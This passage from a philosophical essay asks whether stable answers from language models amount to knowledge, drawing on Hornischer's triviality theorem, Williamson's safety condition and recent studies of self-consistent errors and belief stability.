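- **Robustness:** φ → □φ, for every trustworthy φ.
- **Countermodels:** if φ is trustworthy and the model fails to show it on some input, then there is an input on which the model robustly fails to show it. A digit reader may hesitate between a 1 and a 7, but there should be some image, perhaps a clear 2 or a black square, that it robustly doesn't call a 7.
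- **Moore-closure:** if φ is trustworthy, so is φ ∨ □¬φ. This second behaviour amounts to not being easily tricked, since either the model already shows φ or no similar input will make it do so.

The last of these names comes from G. E. Moore's sentence "p, but I don't know that p", which can be true although nobody can know it. Frederic Fitch used the same kind of sentence in a proof he published in 1963, which he owed to an anonymous referee, later identified as Alonzo Church. Fitch's lemma says that if every truth can be known, every truth is already known. If p is true and nobody knows it, then "p, and nobody knows p" is also true. But nobody could know this second truth, because knowing it would require knowing p, which would make its second half false.

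Hornischer keeps the form of this proof and replaces "it is possible that" with "on some input" and "known" with "robustly". Write ◇φ for "the model shows φ on at least one similar input". The proof then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that φ is trustworthy and that on some input s the model doesn't show φ, although it does on a similar input.
2. Then φ ∨ □¬φ is false on s, because the model can be tricked.
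3. By Moore-closure φ ∨ □¬φ is trustworthy, so by Countermodels there is an input s′ on which it is robustly false.
4. A robust failure of "φ or □¬φ" includes a robust failure of φ. So no input similar to s′ brings out φ.
5. By Factivity, φ ∨ □¬φ is also false on s′ itself. So some input similar to s′ does bring out φ, which contradicts step 4.

Hence there is no such s, and ◇φ implies φ. By Robustness, φ implies □φ, and therefore ◇φ implies □φ. The converse follows from Factivity, so ◇φ ↔ □φ. If the model shows a trustworthy behaviour on one similar input, it shows that behaviour on all of them. Hornischer calls this triviality because there is then no boundary between inputs where the model shows φ and similar inputs where it doesn't.

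How bad that is depends on what counts as similar. If only exact synonyms count, the four principles and the conclusion still hold, but the conclusion then means only that the model treats synonymous prompts alike. The model can still answer "Ankara" to every wording of one question and "Istanbul" to every wording of another, which is the behaviour we want.

### Three notions of robustness

Hornischer considers what the theorem implies for three ways of defining robustness. One of them, uniform robustness, uses the same limit ε for every input. If trustworthy behaviour is simply behaviour that is robust in this sense, all four principles hold and triviality follows. Two inputs belong to the same cluster if a chain of similar inputs connects them, and a trustworthy behaviour appears either throughout a cluster or nowhere in it. This is harmless if the clusters match the categories the model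 is supposed to recognize. In many tasks, though, inputs from different categories lie within ε of each other, so Hornischer considers uniform robustness too strong.

Non-uniform robustness lets the margin shrink near a boundary. Suppose an input is a single number and the model outputs "yes" if it is above 0.9. At 0.95, the answer stays the same under any change smaller than 0.05, and at 0.901 under any change smaller than 0.001. Every "yes" has some margin, so every "yes" is robust, and the model can still output "no" elsewhere. The Countermodels principle fails because arbitrarily small changes can turn a "no" into a "yes" only at exactly 0.9, and no input is surrounded entirely by such points.

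This notion is too weak. Typical neural networks respond continuously to their inputs, so a network that recognizes stop signs by a threshold like this one automatically counts as robust, even if a small sticker on the sign can fool it. For prompts, the notion is weaker still if we measure distance in characters. Two different prompts differ by at least one character, so a margin of half a character contains only the prompt itself, and every answer counts as robust.

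The third notion is probabilistic: φ is robust on s if the model shows φ with probability above some threshold τ, such as 0.7, on an input drawn at random, with inputs closer to s more likely to be drawn. This is most-variants accuracy with closer variants given more weight, but without Pritchard's ban on errors in the closest cases. Factivity fails because the model may show φ on most similar inputs but not on the actual one. Hornischer shows that a weaker principle is enough for the theorem, and that this principle holds if τ is at least ½ and the draw for each input selects that same input with probability at least 1 − τ. The theorem then still applies, so avoiding triviality again requires giving up Countermodels.

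Hornischer's example has two inputs and a threshold of ⅔. Suppose the model answers "Ankara" to wording A and abstains on wording B. From A, the chance of drawing A again is ¾; from B, each wording has a chance of ½. Saying "Ankara" is then robust on A, where its chance is ¾. The failure to say "Ankara" is not robust on either wording, since its chance is only ¼ from A and ½ from B.

Triviality also excludes much less under the probabilistic definition than under the uniform one. In the Turkish chain, suppose each middle prompt puts half the weight on itself and a quarter on each of its two neighbours. If the model answers "Ankara" up to prompt 3 and "Istanbul" from prompt 4, then "Ankara" has a chance of ¾ on prompt 3, which is above 0.7, and ¼ on prompt 4. Every "Ankara" is robust, although the model changes its answer between two neighbouring prompts. With that threshold, triviality only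 means that a trustworthy behaviour has no chance between 0.3 and 0.7 on any input. A chain can therefore rule out a guarantee that all variants will agree without ruling out a guarantee that most will.

Hornischer considers probabilistic robustness a promising but unfinished middle way. With any threshold below 1, a model can show each of two behaviours robustly without robustly showing both together. The 90% standard had the same problem with ten questions in ten formats. One remedy he suggests is to borrow from Hannes Leitgeb's theory of belief, which roughly requires a high probability to stay high when further relevant information comes in. In March 2025, he announced that he had also begun a project on synonymy in language models with Shawn Standefer of National Taiwan University.

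### The cold morning

Hornischer's theorem seems to have drawn no published reply so far, but there are many replies to the argument it most resembles, which is Williamson's. Hornischer notes the resemblance himself. Williamson (1996) first published the argument and then made it central to his book *Knowledge and Its Limits*. *Are We Luminous?* (Srinivasan 2013) sets it out in four premises. The argument concerns a woman who feels freezing at dawn, warms up very slowly and feels hot by noon. All morning she attends to whether she feels cold, and she notices no change from one millisecond to the next.

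1. Whenever she feels cold, she knows that she feels cold.
2. If she knows at one moment that she feels cold, she still feels cold a millisecond later.
3. She feels cold at dawn.
4. She doesn't feel cold at noon.

If dawn is six hours before noon, applying the first two premises 21.6 million times, once per millisecond, leads to the conclusion that she feels cold at noon, so the premises can't all be true. The second premise leaves a margin for error, which Williamson derives from safety, since she could easily have been wrong if she had stopped feeling cold a millisecond later. He keeps that premise and rejects the first, concluding that one can feel cold without being in a position to know it. The exceptions are like Hornischer's, since only conditions that hold in every case or in none might be knowable whenever they hold.

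Williamson and Hornischer give up different parts of the same argument. Hornischer wants trustworthy behaviour to be robust wherever it occurs, so he loosens the fixed margin. Williamson keeps the margin and accepts that we don't know some truths about our own feelings. Williamson's choice seems better for answer stability, because the safety condition applies to one belief at a time and doesn't require every true belief to be knowledge. If a model answers prompt 2 correctly and prompt 3 falsely, and prompt 3 is a close case, then by strong safety the model doesn't know the answer to prompt 2. Nothing follows about prompt 1 unless it too has a false answer close by. The chain proof needs φ → □φ on every input, and safety doesn't provide that premise.

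Hornischer's comparison between the Robustness principle and the safety condition holds only in part. Both require stability across similar cases, but his principle applies to kinds of behaviour, so one unstable "Ankara" makes the whole kind untrustworthy. Under the safety condition, the same instability means only that this one answer isn't knowledge. The theorem is therefore a serious problem for a company that promises that all of its model's correct answers are stable, but not for an epistemologist who says that the unstable ones aren't knowledge.

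Williamson's argument also bears on the proposal to count only exact synonyms as variants. In one version, two synonyms slowly drift apart in meaning, until "a mere difference in tone grows into a difference in application". At some point they stop being synonyms, and the speaker may not be able to tell when. Williamson (2008) concludes in *Why epistemology cannot be operationalized* that only with trivial rules can one always know whether one is following them. Accepting only exact synonyms is a rule that blocks the chain, but a tester can't always know that she is following it.

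Most of Williamson's critics attack the second premise. Berker argues in *Luminosity Regained* (2008) that a close case in which the proposition is false threatens knowledge only if the person still believes the proposition in that case. If the woman stops believing that she feels cold at the moment she stops feeling cold, she never has a false belief, and she can know that she feels cold until that moment. Berker thinks that feelings and beliefs about them may be tied together closely enough to make this possible. Srinivasan replies that even if her belief does stop just in time, it could easily have lasted a little longer, given what human beings are like, and that this possible case is close enough to prevent her from knowing.

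A model's answers have no such tie to the facts about Turkish cities, but the model can avoid false belief by abstaining. Suppose that it answers "Ankara" to prompts 1 and 2, asks what the user means by "chief" and "main" in prompts 3 and 4, and then wrongly answers "Ankara" to prompt 5. Its correct answers are unstable, because an abstention follows the second of them. Yet neither is next to a false answer, so as far as this chain goes both are safe, despite the error at prompt 5. An argument like step 3 of the proof fails at an abstention, so a model with some errors could still meet the demand that all its correct answers be safe. Srinivasan's reply suggests checking whether "Ankara" persists a little too long. A tester can put many such chains to the model and record whether it stops to ask before the question changes or goes on answering "Ankara" afterwards.

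## Stable errors: wrong answers repeated every time

When a question about Turkey's capital is changed to ask about its biggest city, a model that still answers "Ankara" is repeating an answer that was right for the original question. A model may also steadily repeat answers that were wrong from the start. These answers are false, so they don't count as knowledge. But they weaken the case for treating stability as a sign of truth, and they may also cast doubt on true answers that a model reaches in the same way.

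### Sixteen identical answers

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted errors of this kind. They took a model's greedy answer to each question and then drew 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5, which allows moderate randomness. If the greedy answer was wrong and all 15 samples meant the same as it did, they called the error self-consistent, and they called every other error inconsistent. They compared answers with a language-inference program, which treated two answers as equivalent if each implied the other. They never changed the wording of a question, so these errors are stable across random draws, but some might change if the question were paraphrased.

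Nine models, ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters, answered science questions from SciQ and trivia questions from TriviaQA. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as model size increased, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

A larger model's stable answers can be more trustworthy than a smaller one's, even when a stability test catches a smaller share of its errors. Suppose a small model answers 100 questions with 50 stable correct answers, 10 stable errors and 40 unstable errors, and a larger model gives 80 stable correct answers, 10 stable errors and 10 unstable errors. The larger model is right in 89% of its stable answers, compared with 83% for the small one. But a tester who looks for unstable answers catches only 50% of the larger model's errors, compared with 80% of the small one's.

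Programs that detect errors often rely on semantic entropy, the measure of scatter that Elbadry and colleagues tried on outdated facts. In its simplest version, the formula is

semantic entropy = −Σ P(g) log P(g)

where P(g) is the share of the sampled answers in g, a group of answers with the same meaning. Ten answers of "Canberra" form one group and have an entropy of 0. Seven of "Canberra" and three of "Sydney" give 0.61, using natural logarithms, and ten different answers give 2.30. The program treats high entropy as a warning.

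The usual measure of how well such warnings work is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect detector scores 1, and a coin toss scores 0.5.

Tan and colleagues tested several detectors on two sets of answers, one in which all the errors were stable and one in which all were unstable. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ:

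| What the detector uses | Stable errors | Unstable errors |
|---|---|---|
| semantic entropy of ten samples | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| average probability of the words in the answer | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| the model's own verdict on its answer | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| a classifier trained on the model's internal states | 0.79 | 0.92 |

The 0.46 largely follows from the definition of a stable error. If 15 samples all agreed with the greedy answer, ten more at the same temperature will nearly always agree too. The entropy of a stable error is therefore about as low as possible, and few right answers can score lower. The other rows are more informative because they don't follow from the definition. Even a classifier with access to the model's internal states was worse at distinguishing stable errors from right answers.

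A second model can help detect stable errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a stable error. When Tan and colleagues combined their classifier with one that used another model's internal states, the AUROC for stable errors in the last row rose from 0.79 to 0.87. But the small overlap doesn't show that the two models err independently. If Llama made stable errors on 3% of all questions, for example, 9.6% would be more than three times the rate expected by chance.

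Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found some evidence of shared errors, with the smaller GPT and Claude models picking the same wrong options more often than chance would explain. The main data came from 53 members of a graduate computer science course, who each drew 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, the largest of these models gave the same answer at least 40 times out of 50 in 77% of cases. In 48% of those cases the answer was wrong. GPT-4.1-mini reached that level of agreement in 62% of cases and was then wrong 36% of the time. These models are no longer current, but Ding saw similar overconfidence in a smaller check on Claude Opus 4.7.

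### Why better models keep their stable errors

Tan and colleagues left the causes open. Later work points to two, and both are also things that make models more useful.

One is reasoning. Some Qwen3 models can answer with or without a written chain of reasoning while using the same weights, so a comparison between the two modes leaves size and training data unchanged. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, sampled eight answers to each problem in both modes and looked only at the wrong ones. If n samples are wrong and n(a) of them give the particular answer a, the chance that two randomly chosen wrong samples agree is

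collision = Σ n(a) × (n(a) − 1) ÷ [n × (n − 1)]

If six wrong samples split four to two between two answers, the share of pairs that match is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) ÷ (6 × 5), or 0.47. With reasoning on, the models were wrong less often, but their wrong answers were more likely to match. The share of matching pairs rose in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, it rose from 0.65 to 0.77 for the smaller model. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average.

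The other likely cause is the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 for models without this training and 0.51 for models with it. The trained models reproduced 68.4% of their high-confidence errors identically in all ten samples. One would expect high-confidence errors to be stable, so this percentage is weak evidence about errors in general.

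The rate of stable errors can differ widely between models. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) put questions about financial reports to three small models and sampled eight answers to each question. Qwen3-8B was the most accurate, at 69.9%, but it gave the same wrong answer all eight times on 19% of questions. Llama-3.1-8B was the least accurate, at 60.1%, but did this on only 5%. Stable errors made up nearly two thirds of Qwen's mistakes and about one eighth of Llama's. A user who trusted only unanimous answers would have been wrong 23% of the time with Qwen and 14% of the time with Llama, although Llama was unanimous on far fewer questions.

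Changing how a question is presented eliminates some of these errors. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) shuffles the options of multiple-choice questions and separates persistent errors, which survive the shuffling, from prompt-sensitive ones, which don't. But errors are not always more fragile than correct answers. Okutomi (2026), in *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, measured how far a model's internal states move when its input changes slightly, and found that they did not clearly move more for confident errors than for confident correct answers.

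### Asking about the neighbours

If an answer can be wrong sixteen times in a row, a tester might do better to ask about related facts. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, did this with 2,000 facts that don't change over time. They gave each fact an average of 7.8 neighbours, such as facts that it presupposes or implies. A model's score on a fact is

S = p(target) × [p(neighbour 1) × … × p(neighbour m)]^(1/m)

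where each p is the share of samples in which the model answers that question correctly. If a model always gets the target right and gets its four neighbours right 100%, 100%, 100% and 50% of the time, S is about 0.84. If it always gets one neighbour wrong, S is 0, however well it does on the rest. A stable error about the target also scores 0, because the formula requires truth as well as agreement.

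Xu and colleagues then tried to mislead the models. Qwen3-30B always correctly named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, until it read that several other agents favoured Jacob Palis. In a pilot test on 995 questions that the model had answered correctly in all 30 samples, this kind of interference cut its accuracy to 33.8%. The main tests used milder interference and reduced accuracy less, especially on facts with consistent neighbours. When other agents disagreed, Qwen3-30B lost 17.6% of its original accuracy on the 35% of facts with the most consistent neighbours and 28.8% on the 35% with the least consistent.

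Consistent answers across neighbouring questions are reassuring only if the tester checks that they are true. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measured whether models apply a concept in the same way across related prompts. In a medical case study, more consistent models were more vulnerable to mistakes that clinicians had confirmed, even after allowing for the models' scores on ordinary benchmarks. A model that applies a mistaken idea consistently will repeat the mistake across related prompts.

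### Graded belief stability

Some researchers have made persistence itself the thing to measure. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, start from Leitgeb's theory of belief, which Hornischer also suggested borrowing, and turn its demand for lasting high probability into a matter of degree. For a statement P that a model believes,

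γ(P) = (number of statements x for which Pr(P | x) > t) ÷ (number of statements x)

Here x is any other statement in the test that the model doesn't disbelieve, Pr(P | x) is the probability of P given x, and t is the threshold for belief. If there are 200 such statements and Pr(P | x) is above t for 180 of them, γ(P) is 0.9.

None of these probabilities is directly visible, so Dies and colleagues estimate them with a probe, a classifier that reads a model's internal states:

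1. They train the probe on labelled statements to give each new statement a probability of being true, false or neither. The "neither" examples are about invented things, such as a city called Norminsk.
2. If "true" comes out highest, they count the statement as a belief. If "neither" does, they count it as a suspended belief, which the model also doesn't reject.
3. They set t at the lowest probability of "true" that any of the model's beliefs received.
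4. For each belief P and each x, they feed the model the sentence "Given x, P" and have a second probe estimate the probability that it is true. This estimate stands in for Pr(P | x).

They applied the method to 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, using statements about where cities are, what drugs treat and what words mean. They then paired beliefs that had similar probabilities from the probe but different γ, and challenged the model three times on each, as a disagreeing user might. They counted any change in the model's support for its first answer as movement, including an increase. The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 10 of the 12 models in each domain, or 30 of 36 settings. The effects were small and uncertain. The median difference in movement was between 0.01 and 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the confidence interval included zero in 24 of the 36 settings.

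γ does not depend on whether a belief is true. Suppose the probe finds that a model believes Palembang is in the Dominican Republic (it is in Indonesia), and that this belief stays above the threshold whatever x the model considers. Then γ is 1, the highest possible score, even though the belief is false. This can happen because Step 2 uses the probe's reading of the model and ignores the correct label. (The probe may also have misread the model, in which case the model doesn't hold the false belief.) Dies and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong judgement which resists all counterevidence would be highly stable without being reliable, and they advise against treating γ as a score to maximize. An earlier study, *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025), looked only at true statements, so it could not reveal stable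 errors. It found that after reading a list of statements about invented things, models often abandoned more than half of the true statements they had accepted.

Even for true beliefs, persistence differs from safety. A belief is persistent if it survives new information, and safe if what the believer might easily have believed on the same basis would also have been true. A schoolgirl who works out a sum correctly may drop her answer when a classmate insists that it is wrong, but her original belief may still have been safe. If she ends up unsure, she has no false belief, and if she adopts the classmate's answer, her false belief comes from trusting him, not from doing the sum. Similarly, the model that switched from Viana to Palis based its false answer on what other agents had said. That answer counts against the safety of the original answer only if recalling a fact and deferring to others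 are similar bases.

### Seven right and three wrong

A model that has never learned where any of ten people was born might guess from their surnames, answering "Sweden" for the four that sound Swedish and "Italy" for the six that sound Italian. It would give the same answers when the questions were repeated or reworded. If all four people with Swedish surnames were born in Sweden, but three of the six with Italian surnames were born in Argentina and the other three in Italy, the model would be right about seven people and wrong about three.

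A model answers ten questions about where people were born and gets seven right. Because it never changes an answer, its consistency is 1.0, and its all-variants accuracy and error-only accuracy are both 0.7. It passes every stability test in use on the seven questions it gets right, but it may still not know where those seven people were born.

Elsa Lindqvist was born in Sweden to parents who had never thought of leaving. The model's belief that she was born there is locally safe, since she could hardly have been born anywhere else. Whether it is globally safe may also depend on the model's beliefs about other people. The model believes that Marco Ferri was born in Italy, but he was born in Buenos Aires. If this is a neighbouring proposition and the model reached it on a similar basis, the belief about Elsa is globally unsafe. The model is wrong in the actual situation, so there is no need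 to imagine a nearby one. The belief probably fails weak safety too, because three errors in ten are too many and too close.

This seems right. Like reading a stopped clock, the model's method gives a correct answer only when the facts happen to fit it. The three stable errors are therefore evidence about the seven stable correct answers, even though nothing in those seven looks suspicious.

The result does depend on how we describe the basis:

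| The basis of the answer about Elsa | Right answers on that basis |
|---|---|
| guessing a birthplace from a surname | 7 of 10 |
| guessing "Sweden" from a Swedish surname | 4 of 4 |
| guessing "Sweden" from the surname Lindqvist | 1 of 1 |

A perfect record on the four people in the second description doesn't make the belief safe. Many people called Lindqvist were born in Minnesota, and the tester could easily have asked about one of them. This holds even if a defender of the model is right to set aside its errors about Italians because Swedish surnames might be a better guide than Italian ones, just as a thermometer can be accurate in one range and not in another. The third description has a perfect record only because it covers a single person. If the rule were right about 999 Swedish surnames in 1,000, the question would be much harder and would resemble the one about whether a bag of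 rubbish will reach the basement.

The opposite extreme, describing the basis as "whatever the model's weights produce", is too broad. One wrong birthplace would then count against every birthplace the model gives, including any it learned from a good biography. A person who knows when her sister was born still knows it even if she guesses a colleague's age wrong. Stable errors cast doubt on stable truths only when the same or a similar process produced both, so it matters whether real models use rules like this one.

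### Do language models use such rules?

The suspicion is almost as old as the LAMA test. *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) describes a quiz contestant who correctly says that the actor Jean Marais was a native speaker of French. Because Jean is a typical French name, the quizmaster then asks about Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name, and the contestant says "Italian". The contestant scores one out of two, but the second answer makes it doubtful that they knew the first. BERT gave the same two answers. It also gave Albanian as the native language of Orane Demazis and Spanish as that of Sylvia Lopez, though both were French-speaking.

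To measure the effect, Poerner and colleagues removed LAMA questions whose answers the name gives away. They first dropped those in which the answer is part of the name, such as who makes the Apple Watch. Then they asked BERT which language, city or country a person's first name and surname were common in, and dropped the question if the correct answer was among its top three guesses. BERT-base's score fell from 29.2% to 22.3% after the first step and to 20.2% after the second. Much of its success on the deleted questions seems to have depended on the names, rather than on those questions being easier. When the researchers replaced each name with a code for the person or thing it stood for, the same deletions lowered the model's score only from 29.1% to 28.2%.

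*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a controlled version of the ten-person case. The researchers invented 20,000 people, gave each one facts such as a birthplace, a university and an employer, and trained small models on descriptions of half of them. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined a fact, and otherwise the researchers chose it at random. They then asked the models where people who were not in the training data had been born. The higher ρ was, the more often a model gave the birthplace that went with the surname, and the harder it was for detectors to separate these made-up answers from facts the model had learned. Training the models to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also worked less well at high ρ, and models of up to a billion parameters did no better than smaller ones.

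Nobody can set ρ for a commercial model, so Wang and colleagues used a substitute for larger models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. They took questions from SimpleQA and checked how often the things named in the question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. A model's ten answers agreed more often when this overlap was higher. One question asks which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. The answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, but a model named the Association for Computing Machinery, which is much more strongly associated with the words "computer scientist". The model may have followed a rule like "computer scientists belong to the ACM", although the overlap alone can't prove it. True answers also tend to appear alongside their subjects, so some of the extra agreement may reflect real knowledge.

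A model can also follow rules of thumb about the form of a question. According to Althoubi, Ding found that accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 50% to 29% when the options were reordered, which suggests that the model often chose an option partly for its position. Anyone who repeated the questions without reordering the options would have mistaken this habit for stable belief.

Most such rules are useful, which makes them hard to notice. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) cites evidence that language models predict nationality from names far better than earlier neural networks did. A model that relied on names would therefore get most birthplaces right, and it would score high for knowledge on a test mainly about people with typical names.

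Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, tried to separate a model's recall of facts from its use of rules of thumb. For example, a model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have learned where the writer was born, or it may be relying only on her Swedish-sounding name. They collected answers about invented people, about whom a model can't have learned any facts, and kept those that appeared among its top three predictions for at least five paraphrases. Each of three older models produced thousands of such answers. So an answer with no fact behind it can hold up well under rewording, though a top-three prediction isn't necessarily the model's first choice.

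Saynova and colleagues then traced which internal components each prediction depended on. Recalled facts depended decisively on a group of middle-layer components that process the subject's name. For answers about invented people, no single position stood out. Using such traces, a small classifier correctly identified which of four kinds a prediction was (recall, rule of thumb, guess or ordinary text) 72–78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

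This gives some support to the view that recall and guessing from a name are different bases. If they are, the errors about Italians would not count against the answer "Sweden" for Astrid Lindgren in a model that had learned it from a biography, but they would still count against "Sweden" for Elsa. The two answers could be equally stable, so no stability score could distinguish them. A tester who can't look inside the model can still ask about people whose names mislead, as the quizmaster did.

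## The Halloween party: whether knowledge can go with unstable answers

The quizmaster assumed that a wrong answer about one actor could show that the contestant hadn't known the answer about another. This assumption is reasonable if knowledge requires safety. Several philosophers deny that it does, and their best-known counterexample involves directions to a Halloween party.

### A party that could have moved

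Juan Comesaña (2005) tells the story in *Unsafe Knowledge*:

1. Andy is giving a Halloween party at a house that is hard to find. He hires Judy to stand at a crossroads and tell guests that the party is down the left road.
2. Andy doesn't want Michael to come. If Judy sees Michael, she must tell him the same thing and then phone Andy at once, so that Andy can move the party to Adam's house, down the right road.
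3. A guest who knows nothing about this plan seriously considers disguising himself as Michael. At the last moment he decides against it.
4. He asks Judy where the party is, and she tells him that it is down the left road. He believes her, and he is right.

The guest seems to know where the party is. Judy is well informed and tells him the truth, and people find parties this way all the time. But he could easily have worn the disguise. Judy would then have told him the same thing, he would have believed her, and Andy would have moved the party. So in a very close case he believes the same proposition falsely, apparently on the same basis. His belief fails local safety and even weak safety. If he knows anyway, safety is not necessary for knowledge.

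Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh had published two similar cases in *Luminosity and the Safety of Knowledge* (2004). In one, a man drinks a glass of water and believes it is pure. The woman next to him has just won a lottery. If she had lost, as she nearly did, she would have slipped a tasteless poison into his glass, and he would still have believed the water was pure. In the other, a volunteer in a memory experiment drinks juice, watches a series of flashes and correctly reports seven. She is in the control group by chance and gets plain juice. The other groups get a drug that disturbs their memory without their noticing. If she had been in one of those groups, she would have seen six flashes and still reported seven. Neta and Rohrbaugh think that the man knows his water is pure and that the volunteer knows how many flashes she saw.

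In all three stories the belief stays the same while the fact changes, as with the stopped clock. Judy would say "left" however the guest worded his question, so his belief is unsafe even though her answers are perfectly stable. The stories therefore affect the case for stability only indirectly. If knowledge doesn't require safety, we can't argue that it requires stable answers on the grounds that safety requires them. Another condition on knowledge, such as adherence, might still require them.

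For a more direct example, suppose instead that every volunteer sees seven flashes, but the drugged ones report five, six or eight. The volunteer with plain juice could then easily have given a different, false answer to the same question, yet she still seems to know that she saw seven.

### What defenders of safety can reply

One reply is that the guest doesn't know. Jones also gets a true belief from a source that normally works when he stops in front of the only real barn for miles, and many philosophers think he lacks knowledge. But Jones is surrounded by fake barns, while nothing at the crossroads misleads anyone that evening. The reply is even less convincing about the glass of water, because it would be odd if a stranger's luck in a lottery decided whether a man knew what he was drinking.

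Bogardus argues more carefully in *Knowledge Under Threat* that these stories confuse a risk to the person shortly before the belief is formed with a risk to the belief itself. On his view, the danger is over once the guest reaches the crossroads without a disguise. This is plausible, but it fits badly with the example of Sally and the red shoes. The shop owner had also made his choice before Sally arrived, but her belief seems unsafe because he could easily have put out white shoes. One could answer that Sally is still in a bad position because she can't tell red shoes from white under red lights, but the guest also can't tell a party that has moved from one that hasn't.

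Bogardus himself doesn't think safety is necessary for knowledge. In his counterexample, a very accurate clock hangs in Smith's office, and someone has left a radioactive isotope near it. The isotope could decay at any moment, which would freeze the clock at 8:22. It hasn't decayed, and the clock is still working perfectly, when Smith looks at it at 8:22 and believes that it is 8:22. This time the danger is present while he forms the belief, because the clock might have frozen a moment too early. Bogardus thinks that Smith knows the time. Smith's clock is working, unlike the one in Russell's example, which was broken and happened to be right.

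Williamson holds that one can't judge whether a case is close without judging whether the person knows, which gives him a reply to all these cases. Either the guest knows and the case with the disguise isn't close in the relevant sense, or that case is close and he doesn't know, so safety remains necessary for knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his warning about using a general idea of safety to decide who knows: "If one tried to do that, one would very likely get it wrong."

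This defence is a problem for anyone who tests language models, because they can then no longer use stability as an independent test of knowledge. The safety condition still rules out certain combinations of judgements. If a model answers one variant falsely, the tester can't count that variant as close, count the answer as a false belief on a similar basis, and still credit the model with knowledge.

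Piller, in *Beware of Safety*, objects to safety without using counterexamples. He compares wanting true beliefs to wanting comfortable shoes. People look for shoes that fit their feet rather than cutting their feet to fit the shoes. Similarly, we want beliefs that fit the facts, whatever the facts are. The standard definition of safety instead holds the belief fixed and requires the facts to go on matching it. Piller thinks nobody has an epistemic interest in that. He thinks we want to be safe from error, which means being able to get the right answer whatever it turns out to be.

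His objection seems strongest against local safety, since global safety already counts errors about neighbouring propositions, which is part of what he wants. If he is right, testers have another reason to change a problem's numbers instead of its wording.

### How finely to describe a basis

Even if one of these replies works and safety is necessary for knowledge, stable answers might not be necessary, because safety ignores errors made on a very different basis. The reason for this restriction comes from an example of Nozick's. A grandmother sees her grandson and knows that he is well. If he were ill, his family would keep him away and tell her he was fine, and she would believe them. But that error would come from trusting her relatives, so it doesn't undermine the knowledge she gets by looking at him.

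Some changes of answer are like this. Suppose Gwen learned her multiplication tables in Welsh. She always says 56 when someone asks her for 7 × 8 in Welsh, but in English she has to translate, and she sometimes says 54. Few people would conclude that she doesn't know the answer when she gives it in Welsh. So a defender of safety can accept that knowledge sometimes goes with unstable answers, provided that recalling the table in Welsh and translating from English are sufficiently different bases.

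The same defence is available for a language model, and there it is hard to stop. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, describe a model that correctly placed Acolman, a municipality, in Mexico, but placed it in Pakistan when the question came with some added context. Whether the second answer counts against the first depends on how one describes the basis:

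| The basis of the answer "Mexico" | Does "Pakistan" have the same basis? |
|---|---|
| whatever the model's weights produce | yes |
| recalling where a place is | yes |
| recalling where a place is, with no added context | no |
| responding to exactly this string of words | no |

This is the generality problem again. Its best-known statement is *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998), in which Earl Conee and Richard Feldman raised it against the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it.

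If people may divide bases however they like, every true belief is safe. When a model answers a question correctly as first asked, we can group all the variants with false answers under one basis and the rest, including the original wording, under another. No false answer then has the same basis as the original answer, so the original answer is safe, whatever the pattern of errors. Even Mary's belief about her temperature is safe if its basis is "reading the thermometer when it happens to be right," which never leads to error.

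Williamson limits such excuses by also counting errors on similar bases. Piller traces this feature to problems about continuous change. The woman who slowly warms up during the morning presumably judges how she feels on a slightly different basis at each moment, so if only errors on exactly the same basis counted, an error one millisecond later would never matter.

Others have tried to find a rule. Comesaña, in *A Well-Founded Solution to the Generality Problem* (2006), suggests that the relevant process is believing p on the basis of certain evidence. This works fairly well for people, but a model without access to documents has little evidence beyond the words of the prompt, so each wording might count as a separate basis. James Beebe (2004) proposes, roughly, that two beliefs come from the same type of process if the mind solves the same kind of problem with the same algorithm and cognitive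 architecture. He then narrows the type by statistical relevance. Beebe's proposal is more promising for language models because researchers can look inside them.

### Two searches for stable internal states

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues tried to measure whether a model is in a similar internal state each time it answers a question about the same fact. They used 2,592 facts and 1,819 mathematical problems, and varied each question's wording, format, context and language. They tested 16 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

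Their first measure, latent state stability (LSS), uses the model's hidden state, a long list of numbers that the model computes at each layer for each piece of text. It works as follows:

1. For each fact and each type of variant, they record the hidden state at the end of the question, just before the model starts to answer, and average it over the variants of that type.
2. They remove whatever change the type of variant makes to all facts alike. Translating questions, for example, may move all their states in much the same way.
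3. They measure how far the fact's state still is from its state under the original wording, and divide this by the typical distance between two different facts of the same kind.
4. They take the median over the types of variant and average it over the last quarter of the layers. If the result is D, then

LSS = 1 ÷ (1 + D)

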